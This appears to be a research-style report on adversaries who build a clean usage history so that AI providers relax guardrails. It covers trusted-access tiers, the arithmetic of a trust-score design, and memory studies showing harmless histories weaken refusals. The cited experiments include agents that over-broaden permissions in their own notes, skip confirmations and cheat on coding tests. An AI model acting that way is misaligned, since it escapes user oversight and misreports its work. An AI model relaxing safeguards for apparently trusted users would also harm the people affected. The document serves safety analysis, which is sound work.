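# Patient adversaries who build user trust before extracting harmful help from AI systems

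## What it means for an AI provider to trust a user

A patient adversary uses an AI system harmlessly for a time so that later harmful requests meet weaker safeguards. The tactic is much older than AI. A shopkeeper may let a regular customer buy on credit after the customer has paid small bills on time for a year. A customer who planned all along to take a van-load of goods on credit and disappear would have paid those bills as promptly as an honest one, so the shopkeeper could not tell the two apart from their payment records.

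AI providers use guardrails, meaning any mechanisms that refuse, filter or limit what a system does for a user. Some guardrails are part of the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, often classifiers, that screen the system's inputs and outputs. An adaptive guardrail is one whose strictness depends on who the user is or how they have behaved. Only adaptive guardrails give a patient adversary a reason to build trust, because other guardrails apply the same rules to a new user and a customer of three years.

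### Why providers treat users differently

The wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be a developer who plans to patch the code, or an attacker who has copied someone else's code and wants to exploit it. Similarly, in biology, a question about how a virus escapes the immune system is routine in vaccine research, but would also interest someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous.

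A provider could refuse all such requests, but that would also deny help to honest experts. This already happens to some extent. Many professional cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

A provider could also answer all such requests, but the objection is that the models have become very capable. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). No security team was watching the network, and a setup error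 gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Because the safeguards were also disabled, the result indicates what they are holding back rather than what an ordinary user can do today.

An AI provider can help defenders without trusting them very much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, is the riskiest situation, and that the risk is much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. Its scanning tool therefore runs a powerful model over a customer's own code and returns the findings without letting the customer prompt the model. This is enough for a team that wants its code fixed, but penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission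 and report the weaknesses they find, need to direct the model themselves. To serve them, the provider has to decide which users to believe when they say they do this work.

### The grounds for trust

A provider can base the decision on a verified identity, on a credential or employer, or on past behaviour.

An identity check ties an account to a real person, whom the provider can ban and the police can find, but it doesn't show what that person intends. A credential (a professional certificate, a job at a known security firm, an entry in a public registry) provides more information, because another body has looked at the person's work. But that body was mostly judging competence, which an attacker may well have.

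Past behaviour is the only ground for trust that the provider observes for itself. It is also the only one that an adversary can manufacture alone, without forging a document or deceiving an employer. By doing ordinary work on the system, the adversary builds a clean history, which is a record of use that never raised a flag, whatever the user's purpose. Some designs combine past behaviour with the other grounds into a trust score, a number that sets how strict the guardrail is.

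### The access programmes now running

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity and enterprises request access for a team, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves further as defenders (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The company's stated principle was that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

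*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) shows how the help a user gets depends on their access tier. The default model declined to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw and offered safer help. The same model wrote the demonstration for a user with trusted access, but would not run it against a live target. A separate model, open only to users who had passed stronger verification, built a workflow for attacking live targets and checked on a local test system that it worked.

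Since August the tiers have been called Blue and Red, as part of Daybreak, which OpenAI describes as the same Trusted Access programme. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the separate screening programs from a general-purpose model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, but leaves the refusals trained into it. Red gives access to models trained for security work, which refuse much less. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) or bypassing a login, GPT‑5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time by default and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the Red model, complied 95.0% of the time.

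The test uses the kind of request that Red is designed to handle, so it understates how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work. It still shows that an adversary who wants attack tools gains little from Blue and a great deal from Red. OpenAI tells developers that neither a verified identity nor Blue approval gives them access to the specialist models. OpenAI introduced the newest of these in *GPT‑6 Cyber* in November. Because of fears about misuse, it went at first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

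Anthropic separates its identity check from its security programme. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users to show a physical government photo ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. It commits to using the data only to confirm who the person is and to meet its legal and safety obligations. Users get reduced safeguards through the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

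| Tier | Who can get it | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work on general models without the separate cyber screening |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations, after a separate approval | Specialist models for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking of vulnerabilities |
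| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Defense Access requires an identity or business check, a description of the work and a promise of basic account security, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires an established testing firm to show proof such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent document from a client job.

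Some uses stay forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Approval also does not carry over to other fields, so a verified penetration tester faces the same biology safeguards as anyone else. OpenAI has a separate route for biology, limited to eligible researchers at approved organisations.

### Whether past use counts

Anthropic's long, specific list of evidence for Defense Access does not include previous use of Claude, and the instructions tell applicants without an account to create one. A person with no history on Claude could therefore apply, and would gain nothing by first building up a record of harmless use. A small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year, but that requirement concerns its record outside Anthropic. Past use can still count against a user, because Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access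 if it sees activity that violates its policies. It requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can check for violations.

OpenAI is vaguer about what earns trust. In its April announcement, it said that risk depends partly on the "trust signals" around a user and described expanding access based on "real signals of trust" instead of manual decisions, but it did not define those signals. A long record of harmless use would be an obvious candidate, but OpenAI neither confirmed nor ruled it out.

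OpenAI has been clearer about how it treats accounts it distrusts. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for "accounts assessed as higher risk" but doesn't explain how OpenAI assesses them. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra adds that OpenAI trained this adjustment into the model itself. OpenAI may also temporarily restrict an account once its activity passes certain thresholds. A plausible reason for withholding the details is that a published formula would show adversaries what to imitate.

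So both companies say they tighten the guardrail after bad conduct, but neither says it loosens the guardrail after good conduct. A clean history would still help under such rules, by keeping an account out of the higher-risk group and letting a user who has already gained access keep it.

### How a trusted account comes to do harm

A trusted user may have planned from the start to misuse that trust, which makes them a patient adversary in the full sense. Everything the provider checked may be true, including the user's name, employer and certificates, because the user misrepresented only their intention, which no document records.

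An account holder may also start out honest and change later. Debt, a grievance against an employer or pressure from a criminal group could cause this. Organisations have long faced the same problem with insiders, people with authorised access who can misuse it. Even a perfect review of the holder's early record would find no deception, because there was none. The people using a company account can also change, because Anthropic lets administrators add people without a new application. In the two upper tiers, anyone added must belong to the team named in the original application.

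Sometimes somebody else buys or steals the account and gets its clean history. OpenAI requires stronger login protection for individuals who use its most permissive models, which makes theft harder but does less to prevent sales, because the real owner cooperates. There is little public evidence on sales. In *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that unofficial channels for access to ChatGPT and its coding tool were easy to find. That is one customer's observation, and it doesn't show how many accounts are sold or whether any of them had trusted status.

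Finally, the credential may have been false. Anthropic asks for independently checkable links, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. It relies on the applicant's word for other parts of the application, including the confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance. An adversary with a convincing false credential can seek harmful help immediately, without first building trust.

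Better checks at enrolment help against forged credentials, and more secure logins help against account theft. Neither does much to stop a genuine professional who intends harm from the start or comes to intend it two years later. A provider's protection against those people depends on what it can observe after approval and how much it lets any one account do.

### Two tactics that resemble patience

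Splitting a task also spreads misuse over time. The adversary divides a harmful project into parts that each look innocent and asks for them separately. Every part contributes to the harm, and the method needs no reputation, so the requests could come from several new accounts. A user can instead escalate within one conversation, starting with something mild and moving forward in small steps, counting on the model to continue in the same direction. This advantage comes from the conversation itself, so a user who opens a new one generally has to start again.

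An adversary who builds trust patiently can begin with requests unrelated to the later harmful one. Months of spreadsheet work may be enough if the guardrail counts that history in the user's favor. The adversary is trying to loosen the guardrail, after which the harmful request can be a single plain message. The adversary can also get the safeguards loosened first and then split the harmful task into smaller requests.

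A detector that reassembles the parts of a split task will find nothing in a patient adversary's first months, because the adversary hasn't yet asked for any of the parts. OpenAI reported that GPT‑6 Astra was better at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) over long exchanges, which is relevant to escalation. It also improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations, which is relevant to splitting. But OpenAI described widening the context available to its monitoring systems for "high risk users". If only those users are monitored this way, the systems will miss a patient adversary who has spent months staying out of that group.

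## How a clean history loosens safeguards

A clean history can loosen a safeguard by design, when a program converts the user's record into a trust score and relaxes the guardrail once the score is high enough. It can also do so unintentionally. An assistant that carries notes from earlier conversations into a new one may read a harmful request more charitably than it would read the same request from a stranger.

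The public information about trust scores comes from research designs, but the most widely used assistants already have memory.

### A trust score for users

*Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) describes what seems to be the first guardrail that adjusts to a trust score for each user. Its motivating example is a police officer who needs to ask about criminal methods for work. A fixed guardrail refuses every time, whatever credentials the officer shows. In the paper's design, every user has a trust score, T, between 0 and 1. The system answers harmless requests regardless of the score, but answers requests that break the safety rules only if T reaches a threshold.

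One part of the score, direct interaction trust (DT), comes from the user's own messages:

DT = (a + IC·w + 1) / (a + b·n + 2)

Here a is the number of safe messages and b is the number of unsafe ones. The factor n makes an unsafe message count more than a safe one. IC measures consistency, and w is its weight. Without n and the consistency term, the formula is a textbook way to estimate someone's reliability from counts of successes and failures. A user with no record starts at one half, and the score climbs towards 1 as safe messages accumulate.

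To measure consistency, the system represents each message as a vector (a list of numbers that captures its meaning) and compares the current message with recent ones. The result is 1 if the vectors all point in the same direction and 0.25 if they are unrelated, so a harmful request that looks nothing like the user's earlier work earns a smaller bonus. But the term appears only in the numerator, so it can raise the score but never lower it below what the message counts alone would give. It also has very little effect on the score of a user with a long record. If w is 1 and the user has sent 500 safe messages, the term adds at most 0.002.

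The other part, authority-verified trust (AT), comes from third parties who vouch for the user, such as a university that confirms an email address. Each third party rates the user, and the system multiplies the rating by a measure of how relevant the user's profession is to the question. AT is a weighted average of these products. A third party gets more weight if the system ranks its authority highly, if its rating agrees with the user's own average DT, or if it has more favourable facts about the user, such as a job title, a reputation or family background.

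The system then blends the two parts:

T = η·AT + (1 − η)·DT

The weight η depends mainly on the rank of the third party that vouches for the user. If that party has the top rank, η is 1 and DT doesn't affect the score. If it has a low rank, or as soon as the user's average DT falls below a set minimum, η is 0 and only DT counts. Otherwise, η rises with DT. Oddly, this means that a better record makes the score of a user with middling credentials depend more on those credentials and less on the record.

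The score can determine which of several levels of access a user gets. In a demonstration about explosives by Hu and colleagues, a chemist who scored below 0.8 got the same refusal as anyone else. A score above 0.8 gave access to general information, and only a score of at least 0.95 gave access to the most dangerous material. For topics where misuse could be catastrophic, they suggest that a human expert should also have to approve access, however high the score.

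### How well the design performed

For the main test, the researchers sorted 520 harmful prompts from public datasets by whether the topic matched the user's profession. They then compared their guardrail with several others, all of which they had configured to recognise the user as an expert.

| Guardrail | Sensitive questions allowed in the user's field | Sensitive questions allowed outside it |
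|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' design | 97.53% | 0.83% |
| GPT-4's own refusals | 27.16% | 3.07% |
| Nvidia NeMo | 48.15% | 40.94% |
| Llama Guard | 96.30% | 89.94% |

GPT-4 refused most of what the expert was supposed to get, while Llama Guard, a separate screening model, allowed nearly everything. Only the new design clearly distinguished between the expert's field and other fields.

However, privacy rules kept real user data out of reach, so Hu and colleagues invented user profiles with simulated ratings, professions and social information. The test also started from a user whose trust was already established. It measured how well the system matches a question to a profession, and did not test whether good behaviour identifies people with good intentions. The 97.53% success rate for honest experts is also the share of harmful requests in their field that the system would grant to an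 adversary with the same profile.

In another experiment, the researchers removed parts of the score one at a time for a user with a high rating from medium-ranked authorities. With the full score, 61.11% of interactions got the most relaxed setting. That share rose to 78.33% without the check on professional relevance and to 82.78% without the third parties' ratings. All five parts they removed belonged to AT. They did not do the same for DT, so the experiment doesn't show how much a user's past behaviour contributed.

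### What a long record buys

The formula for DT shows how much a long record helps a user. Consider a hypothetical user with only low-ranked credentials, so that T equals DT. In this example, the consistency term is zero, each unsafe message counts ten times (n = 10) and the threshold is 0.8. Hu and colleagues leave n as a symbol, so the value of 10 is illustrative. The example also ignores the decay of old messages.

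After 10 safe messages, the user's score is 11/12, or about 0.92. One flagged message lowers it to 11/22, or 0.5, and the user loses access. After 500 safe messages, the score is 501/502. Twelve flagged messages lower it only to 501/622, or about 0.81, which is still enough to keep access. The user loses access after the thirteenth, which lowers the score to 501/632, or about 0.79.

| Safe messages beforehand | Flagged messages needed to lose access at 0.8 | Flagged messages needed to lose access at 0.95 |
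|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Never had access |
| 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 500 | 13 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 6 |

In this example, the guardrail correctly recognises the flagged messages as unsafe, but the system still answers them when the user's score is above the threshold. If the system updates the score before it answers, as the equations imply, the user with 500 safe messages gets twelve harmful answers and the newcomer gets none.

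With these settings, every 40 safe messages allow one more flagged message. At the 0.95 threshold, it takes 190. The designer can raise this number by choosing a larger n, but the increase also applies to honest users. A security researcher with weak credentials who needs sensitive answers for work must also send more than 40 harmless messages for each sensitive one, or eventually lose access. The formula gives the same result for this researcher as for an adversary who uses the access sparingly. The design avoids this problem for people with top credentials only by ignoring their behaviour.

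Users can also win back lost trust easily. The user who lost access at the thirteenth flagged message would regain it after 23 more safe ones. Hu and colleagues regard recovery as a merit and compare it to programmes that let people who defaulted on a debt rebuild their credit. They mention periodic resets and stricter penalties to stop attackers from abusing recovery, but the published formula includes neither.

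The full model gives older messages less weight and counts only a fixed number of recent ones, so a long record would protect the user less than in this example. How much less depends on how quickly the weight declines and how many messages the model counts.

### The "wolf in sheep's clothing" defence

Hu and colleagues consider users who hide bad intentions behind harmless messages, which they call the "wolf in sheep's clothing" case, and argue that their design counters it effectively. Their evidence is a simulation in which a user with low authority mixes benign and sensitive queries to try to get past the guardrail. Each sensitive query lowers DT, the benign queries in between do not make up for it, and the user loses access.

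The example above suggests why this works. If one flagged message cancels 40 safe ones, a user who alternates between the two will fall below the threshold almost immediately. The simulation did not include a more patient user, who builds a long clean record and then makes one harmful request. That user's score would be near the top of the scale before the request, and a single flagged message would hardly lower it.

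The researchers also argue that attackers tend to have short histories and therefore low trust, but a patient adversary builds a long history. Even a short history does little to keep trust low under the formula. If the consistency term is again zero and nothing has decayed, a user with no flagged messages reaches a trust score of 0.8 after three safe messages and 0.95 after eighteen.

A more basic difficulty is that the defence depends on the classifier's accuracy, because the score falls only when the system classifies a message as unsafe. If the adversary's harmful request looks like ordinary professional work, the system classifies it as safe and raises the score.

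Another problem is that flagged messages do not reduce trust through DT for users with top-ranked credentials, because their η is 1. The system rechecks credentials after every ten high-risk interactions, which would help against a forged or expired credential, but a genuine professional who has decided to misuse the system would pass again.

### Later designs

Several later systems use similar arithmetic to score AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) instead of human users. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) keeps running counts of an agent's successes and failures, shrinks both counts at every step and gives failures extra weight. If failures count three times as much as successes, an agent that behaves well 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75, and one that behaves well 30% of the time at about 0.13. Because the counts keep shrinking, an agent can build up only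 limited credit for good conduct.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) tracks agents that write to a shared memory and blocks those whose trust score falls too low. Each new signal about an agent changes its score less as its record grows, so "accumulated history resists rapid change". After 500 signals, a new one has a sixth of the effect it would have had at the start. This keeps scores stable, but it also lets an agent with a long good record misbehave for longer before the system blocks it.

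Under *SAFEFLOW* (2025), an agent earns more access slowly, when a statistical estimate of its reliability passes a threshold such as 0.98. If it mishandles information, it immediately loses access to that level of information. A long record helps the agent gain trust but does not excuse a violation, whereas in Hu and colleagues' formula, 500 safe messages soften the effect of one. The rule still depends on detecting violations, and it would be harsh on human users if false alarms were common.

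Designs that sort human users have relied more on who the person is. *sudoLLM* (2025) assumes the provider already knows which users are trusted experts and which are laypeople, and trains the model to answer the two groups differently. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) also proposes basing access on user verification, and warns that certificates available only in some countries could shut out legitimate researchers. Both designs are closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

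### Remembered conversations

Long-term memory lets an assistant carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have it (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, *PersistBench*, 2026). Deployed assistants usually insert stored notes as text into the instructions the model reads at the start of a conversation. Other systems search a larger store and retrieve only the notes that seem relevant. In both cases, the model reads a new request alongside part of the user's history, and no trust score is involved.

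*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a clean history weakens refusals. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, uses ten fictional users whose long dialogue histories cover routines, hobbies, work and plans, with nothing malicious in them. The researchers gave assistants 750 harmful queries from eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and privacy, with and without access to these histories. They kept the rest of the prompt the same. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96.3% of a sample of 160 answers.

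The experiments covered five models and five memory frameworks, software packages that store and retrieve notes for a model. Averaged over the eight categories, every combination of model and framework gave more harmful answers with memory than without it.

| Model | Harmful answers without memory | Harmful answers with memory, lowest to highest framework |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
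| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues report these as relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. In absolute terms, the increases ranged from less than four percentage points to about 22. The model with the largest relative increase was fairly safe without memory, so its starting figure was low. Even with memory, the assistants gave harmless answers to most of the harmful queries.

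The researchers call the cause "intent legitimation", meaning that the model uses what it knows about the user to infer an innocent purpose. In one example, a user asked how to modify hobby equipment for what looked like an illegal purpose. The model refused when it had no memory, but when it had memories of the user's hiking, cycling and camping trips, it treated the request as a creative project and began to help.

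They also found some evidence of this inside Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the open models. They identified a direction in the model's internal representations that separated clearly harmful requests from clearly harmless ones. Harmful queries lay near the harmful end when the model had no memory and moved towards the harmless end when it did. This fits the explanation, but it comes from one small model and doesn't prove that the shift caused the harmful answers.

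### Which memories matter

To find out which memories have this effect, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, illness or loneliness, to some users' histories and kept the harmful queries the same. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the added theme, and stayed level or fell in the others. For example, a history of money worries could make a question about financial crime look like a desperate person's practical problem.

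The researchers concluded from this that the match of topic drives the effect, not the amount of memory, but their appendix shows that more memories also make the effect larger. As GPT-4o-mini received more memories with each query, its rate of harmful answers rose steadily. Between one memory and ten, the rate went from 25.1% to 31.2% with one framework and from 26.4% to 31.9% with another.

A patient adversary would need a different history to exploit a trust score than to exploit a system's memory of the user. Months of spreadsheet work would raise a trust score, but would probably do little to make a request about a dangerous chemical seem legitimate to a system that remembers the user. A history of plausible chemistry questions would help more with that request, but it would also give the provider more relevant behaviour to examine.

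Memory also had a stronger effect when requests fit the user's remembered life. Guo and colleagues generated 1,986 harmful queries that drew on the fictional users' circumstances. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of them harmfully, about the same rate as for the ordinary queries. With memories from one of the frameworks, it answered 29.3% of them harmfully, compared with 23.2% of the ordinary queries. The rate reached 40.8% for a user who had lost close family members and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, but was 15.9% for one who mostly discussed daily routines.

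The fictional users in PS-Bench were not trying to manipulate the assistant, so the benchmark does not show how well a deliberate attempt would work. An adversary could choose what the assistant remembers, which might make the effect larger. But PS-Bench tested each harmful query on its own, while a real adversary would probably need a longer exchange, giving the model more chances to detect the harmful purpose. PS-Bench also did not test a separate classifier that reads only the request and the answer. The memories should not affect such a classifier, since they are not part of its input.

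### A reminder to the model

Guo and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the memories in place. Before answering, the assistant checks whether any retrieved memories might make the request seem more acceptable than it is. If so, it adds a short reminder that personal information must not justify or soften a safety-critical request.

In tests on GPT-4o-mini with three memory frameworks, this reduced harmful answers by an average of about 27.4%. With two of the frameworks, the rate of harmful answers fell from between 28% and 29% to below 20%, lower than the model's 23.1% without memory. With the third, A-Mem, it fell from 29.7% to 24.1%.

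The effect on usefulness also varied by framework. One got slightly better at answering questions about the user's past, another got slightly worse, and A-Mem lost more than a third of its score on one of the two measures. The effect seems to depend on how a system stores its notes, so a provider would have to measure it on its own product.

The fix counteracts the extra leniency that memory causes, but it does not address the model's ordinary weaknesses. The model still gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the harmful queries.

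### Newer models

PS-Bench tested models that are well behind the current ones, which may refuse more reliably. In the closest tests on newer models, harmless memories still change the models' behaviour, but these tests measure other kinds of failure.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied six models, including several Claude models up to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user replied that the agent did not need to keep asking. The agent then wrote itself a note for future use. In a new session, the researchers gave it that note and a simulated high-stakes task in which a quick look around would reveal a reason to stop and check.

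Without memory, the agents acted unsafely in less than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes were part of the problem, since 93% of the 599 reviewed described a broader permission than the user had given. But the two models also acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when they had the raw transcript of the earlier session.

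Topic mattered much less here than in PS-Bench. Permission that came from coding chores had about the same effect on everyday tasks, probably because a rule like "don't ask for confirmation" can apply to anything, while an innocent explanation for a harmful request has to suit the subject.

Greater ability did not always protect a model. In another experiment, agents legitimately updated out-of-date software tests, then faced coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Notes from the earlier work raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while the rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, rose only from 18% to 19%. But notes from conversations with users who wanted emotional support raised the share of fallacies that Fable 5 missed in users' arguments from 18.7% to 24.2%.

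These experiments show that recent models still apply a harmless memory beyond the situation it came from, which is also the failure in intent legitimation. They don't measure whether a model helps a malicious user. An agent that skips a confirmation mostly endangers its own user, and one that overlooks a fallacy is too lenient.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested how growing memory affects AI office assistants. They gave the assistants the same test questions at different points in a long series of harmless tasks, and counted violations, such as leaks of private information, that did not occur without memory. In two simulated workplaces, systems that searched widely through old memories reached rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while a system that favoured recent memories often stayed between 10% and 20%. These figures depend on the chosen questions,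 so they do not estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use.

When the researchers shuffled the order of the earlier tasks, the upward trend mostly remained, so the accumulated material mattered more than its order. Nobody has shown that refusals work the same way. If they do, the age of an account would be a poor guide to the risk from its memory, because a user could accumulate the same material in a week or a year.

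The same study tested four newer models as coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The researchers filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine developer work and measured how often they exposed passwords or other credentials. The rate rose with the length of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, though least for Opus. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on one platform but reached 30% on the other, so the software around the model made a considerable difference.

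Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, would agree with a user's remembered beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 97%. The researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that would provoke this failure, so the figure describes hard cases, not typical conversations. The tests did not include harmful requests.

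### Filtering what the assistant remembers

A provider could also try to keep dangerous memories away from the model. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, stored unsafe habits, such as a preference for weak encryption during debugging, in the memories of four assistants. The share of generated code with security flaws rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. A filter on the stored notes caught every risky one in the test and restored the code's usual level of security.

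That filter worked because each note was itself unsafe. A patient adversary's clean history may contain only true, harmless facts about a person's work and interests. Liang and colleagues make the same point about their experiments, where filters for malicious content "have nothing to catch".

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a check that screens each new request together with the memories retrieved for it, before the model answers. It caught 97% of the violations in a simulated medical office and 98% in a simulated university registry, but it also raised many false alarms. The check can discard the suspect memories or have the model answer without any. If a user with a long clean history made a harmful request, answering without memory would make the model handle it like a request from a stranger.

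## How long insiders wait before they abuse trust

Relaxing a guardrail for users with long clean histories makes sense only if people who would abuse that trust usually reveal themselves early. Employers have long trusted staff on the same assumption, and the cases of insiders they eventually caught give some idea of how reliable it is.

Most of the evidence concerns bank fraud and espionage, where offenders often did years of ordinary work before they abused trust. Few of the known spies had planned from the start to spy. The fraud research does not establish when the offenders made their plans.

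### Fraud at banks

Detailed figures on timing come from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, which worked with the US Secret Service. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 fraud cases from 2005 onwards, most of them at banks and other financial firms. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds. The researchers included the other 13, committed by outsiders, for an informal comparison.

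The researchers started with Secret Service files and chose insider cases in which the offender had used information technology, the victim was a US organisation, and a conviction, a confession or similarly reliable evidence confirmed what had happened. They left out simple thefts from cash drawers and cases with too little information. They then searched news reports and court records and interviewed investigators. Trained coders entered each case into a database following a written codebook, and a second coder checked for omissions.

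In the 47 insider cases with available dates, employees had worked for an average of more than five years before their first known fraud, and it took about 32 more months for anyone to detect it. The victims then took nearly five more months to ask the police for help.

CERT has since expanded its collection to more than 1,600 insider incidents of all kinds. *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) again put the time from hiring to fraud at about five years, but the time from the start of the fraud to its detection at 42 months. In one of its examples, a manager stole almost $50 million over almost 20 years.

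The study doesn't show that the offenders spent their five years of honest work waiting for an opportunity. Cummings and colleagues found personal or financial troubles behind some of the frauds, but no common trigger. They also caution that some offenders may have started planning, or even stealing, before the first fraud that investigators found.

Individual cases varied widely. A vice president at a credit union began charging personal expenses to a company card soon after joining. A branch manager at a national bank at first refused to sell customers' details to an identity thief, then gave in when his father pressed him. Over three months he handed over information on 25 people, and the thief's team stole $228,000.

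One accountant's case best illustrates the danger of a clean history. Because she had performed well, her employer gave her sole responsibility for the accounts of two client companies. She later added a fake employee to one client's payroll and used it to pay herself. Over six years she stole more than $100,000, which she said she spent on daily expenses and credit card debt. Her early work may have been sincere, but because of it her employer stopped having a second person check the accounts.

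### Whether earned trust buys time

Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for other employees, and the median loss was about $200,000, compared with $112,000. *Illicit Cyber Activity Involving Fraud* (Trzeciak, 2013) attributed the trust in managers to a "period of loyal service" and the trust in other employees to their duties.

The managers' longer frauds fit the idea that a good record helps an insider avoid suspicion, but Cummings and colleagues attribute them to managers' better access to information and lighter supervision. Frauds by accountants who were not managers lasted even longer, 41 months on average, although there were only six of these accountants. Often nobody else was checking their books. Frauds by customer service staff, whose work was easier to audit, lasted only 10 months. What an employee's job allowed them to hide seems to have mattered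 at least as much as how they had earned the employer's trust.

Cummings and colleagues also concluded that "low and slow" criminals did more damage. Schemes that lasted at least 32 months cost the victim about $479,000 on average, and shorter ones about $382,750. The difference is only 25%, and the researchers acknowledge that the data show no definite correlation between length and loss. The largest fraud in the study, which cost $28 million, must have been left out of both averages, because it alone would have pushed either one well above $479,000. Including it would have made the gap much wider or reversed it, depending on how long that fraud lasted.

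The shorter schemes took much more money per month, which probably made them easier to notice. The longer ones consisted of many small thefts, at least 18 in every case where the researchers knew the number. This suggests that a trusted user who misuses an AI system a little at a time may go undetected longer than one who asks for everything at once.

### What the fraud figures leave out

The study included only detected frauds, almost all of which ended in a conviction. Victims often choose not to prosecute because the sum is small, the case is difficult or they want to avoid bad publicity. A bank employee dismissed for petty theft in the first month would probably not appear in the study, so the true average wait before fraud may be shorter than five years. Undetected frauds are also missing, so the true average time to detection is probably longer than 32 months.

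The researchers also had no comparison group of honest employees, so the five-year figure is hard to interpret. If honest colleagues in similar jobs had also worked there for about five years, length of service would not help an employer tell the two groups apart. The figure shows that employees can commit fraud after five good years, but an employer can't use it to estimate how much less likely fraud becomes after that time.

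### Spies who planned ahead and spies who changed

Research on espionage gives more evidence about intentions. The Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department, keeps a database of Americans who spied against their country, compiled mainly from news reports, books and other public sources. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) analysed 150 of them in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* and concluded that "very few people apply for access to classified information intending to commit espionage". Most later decided to spy because of an opportunity, a need for money or a change in their lives.

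Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, was one of those who changed. His marriage failed, his debts grew, and he feared that he would lose his security clearance, and therefore his job, after an upcoming review. He tried to sell secrets to the Soviet Union in 1984, but the FBI intercepted him.

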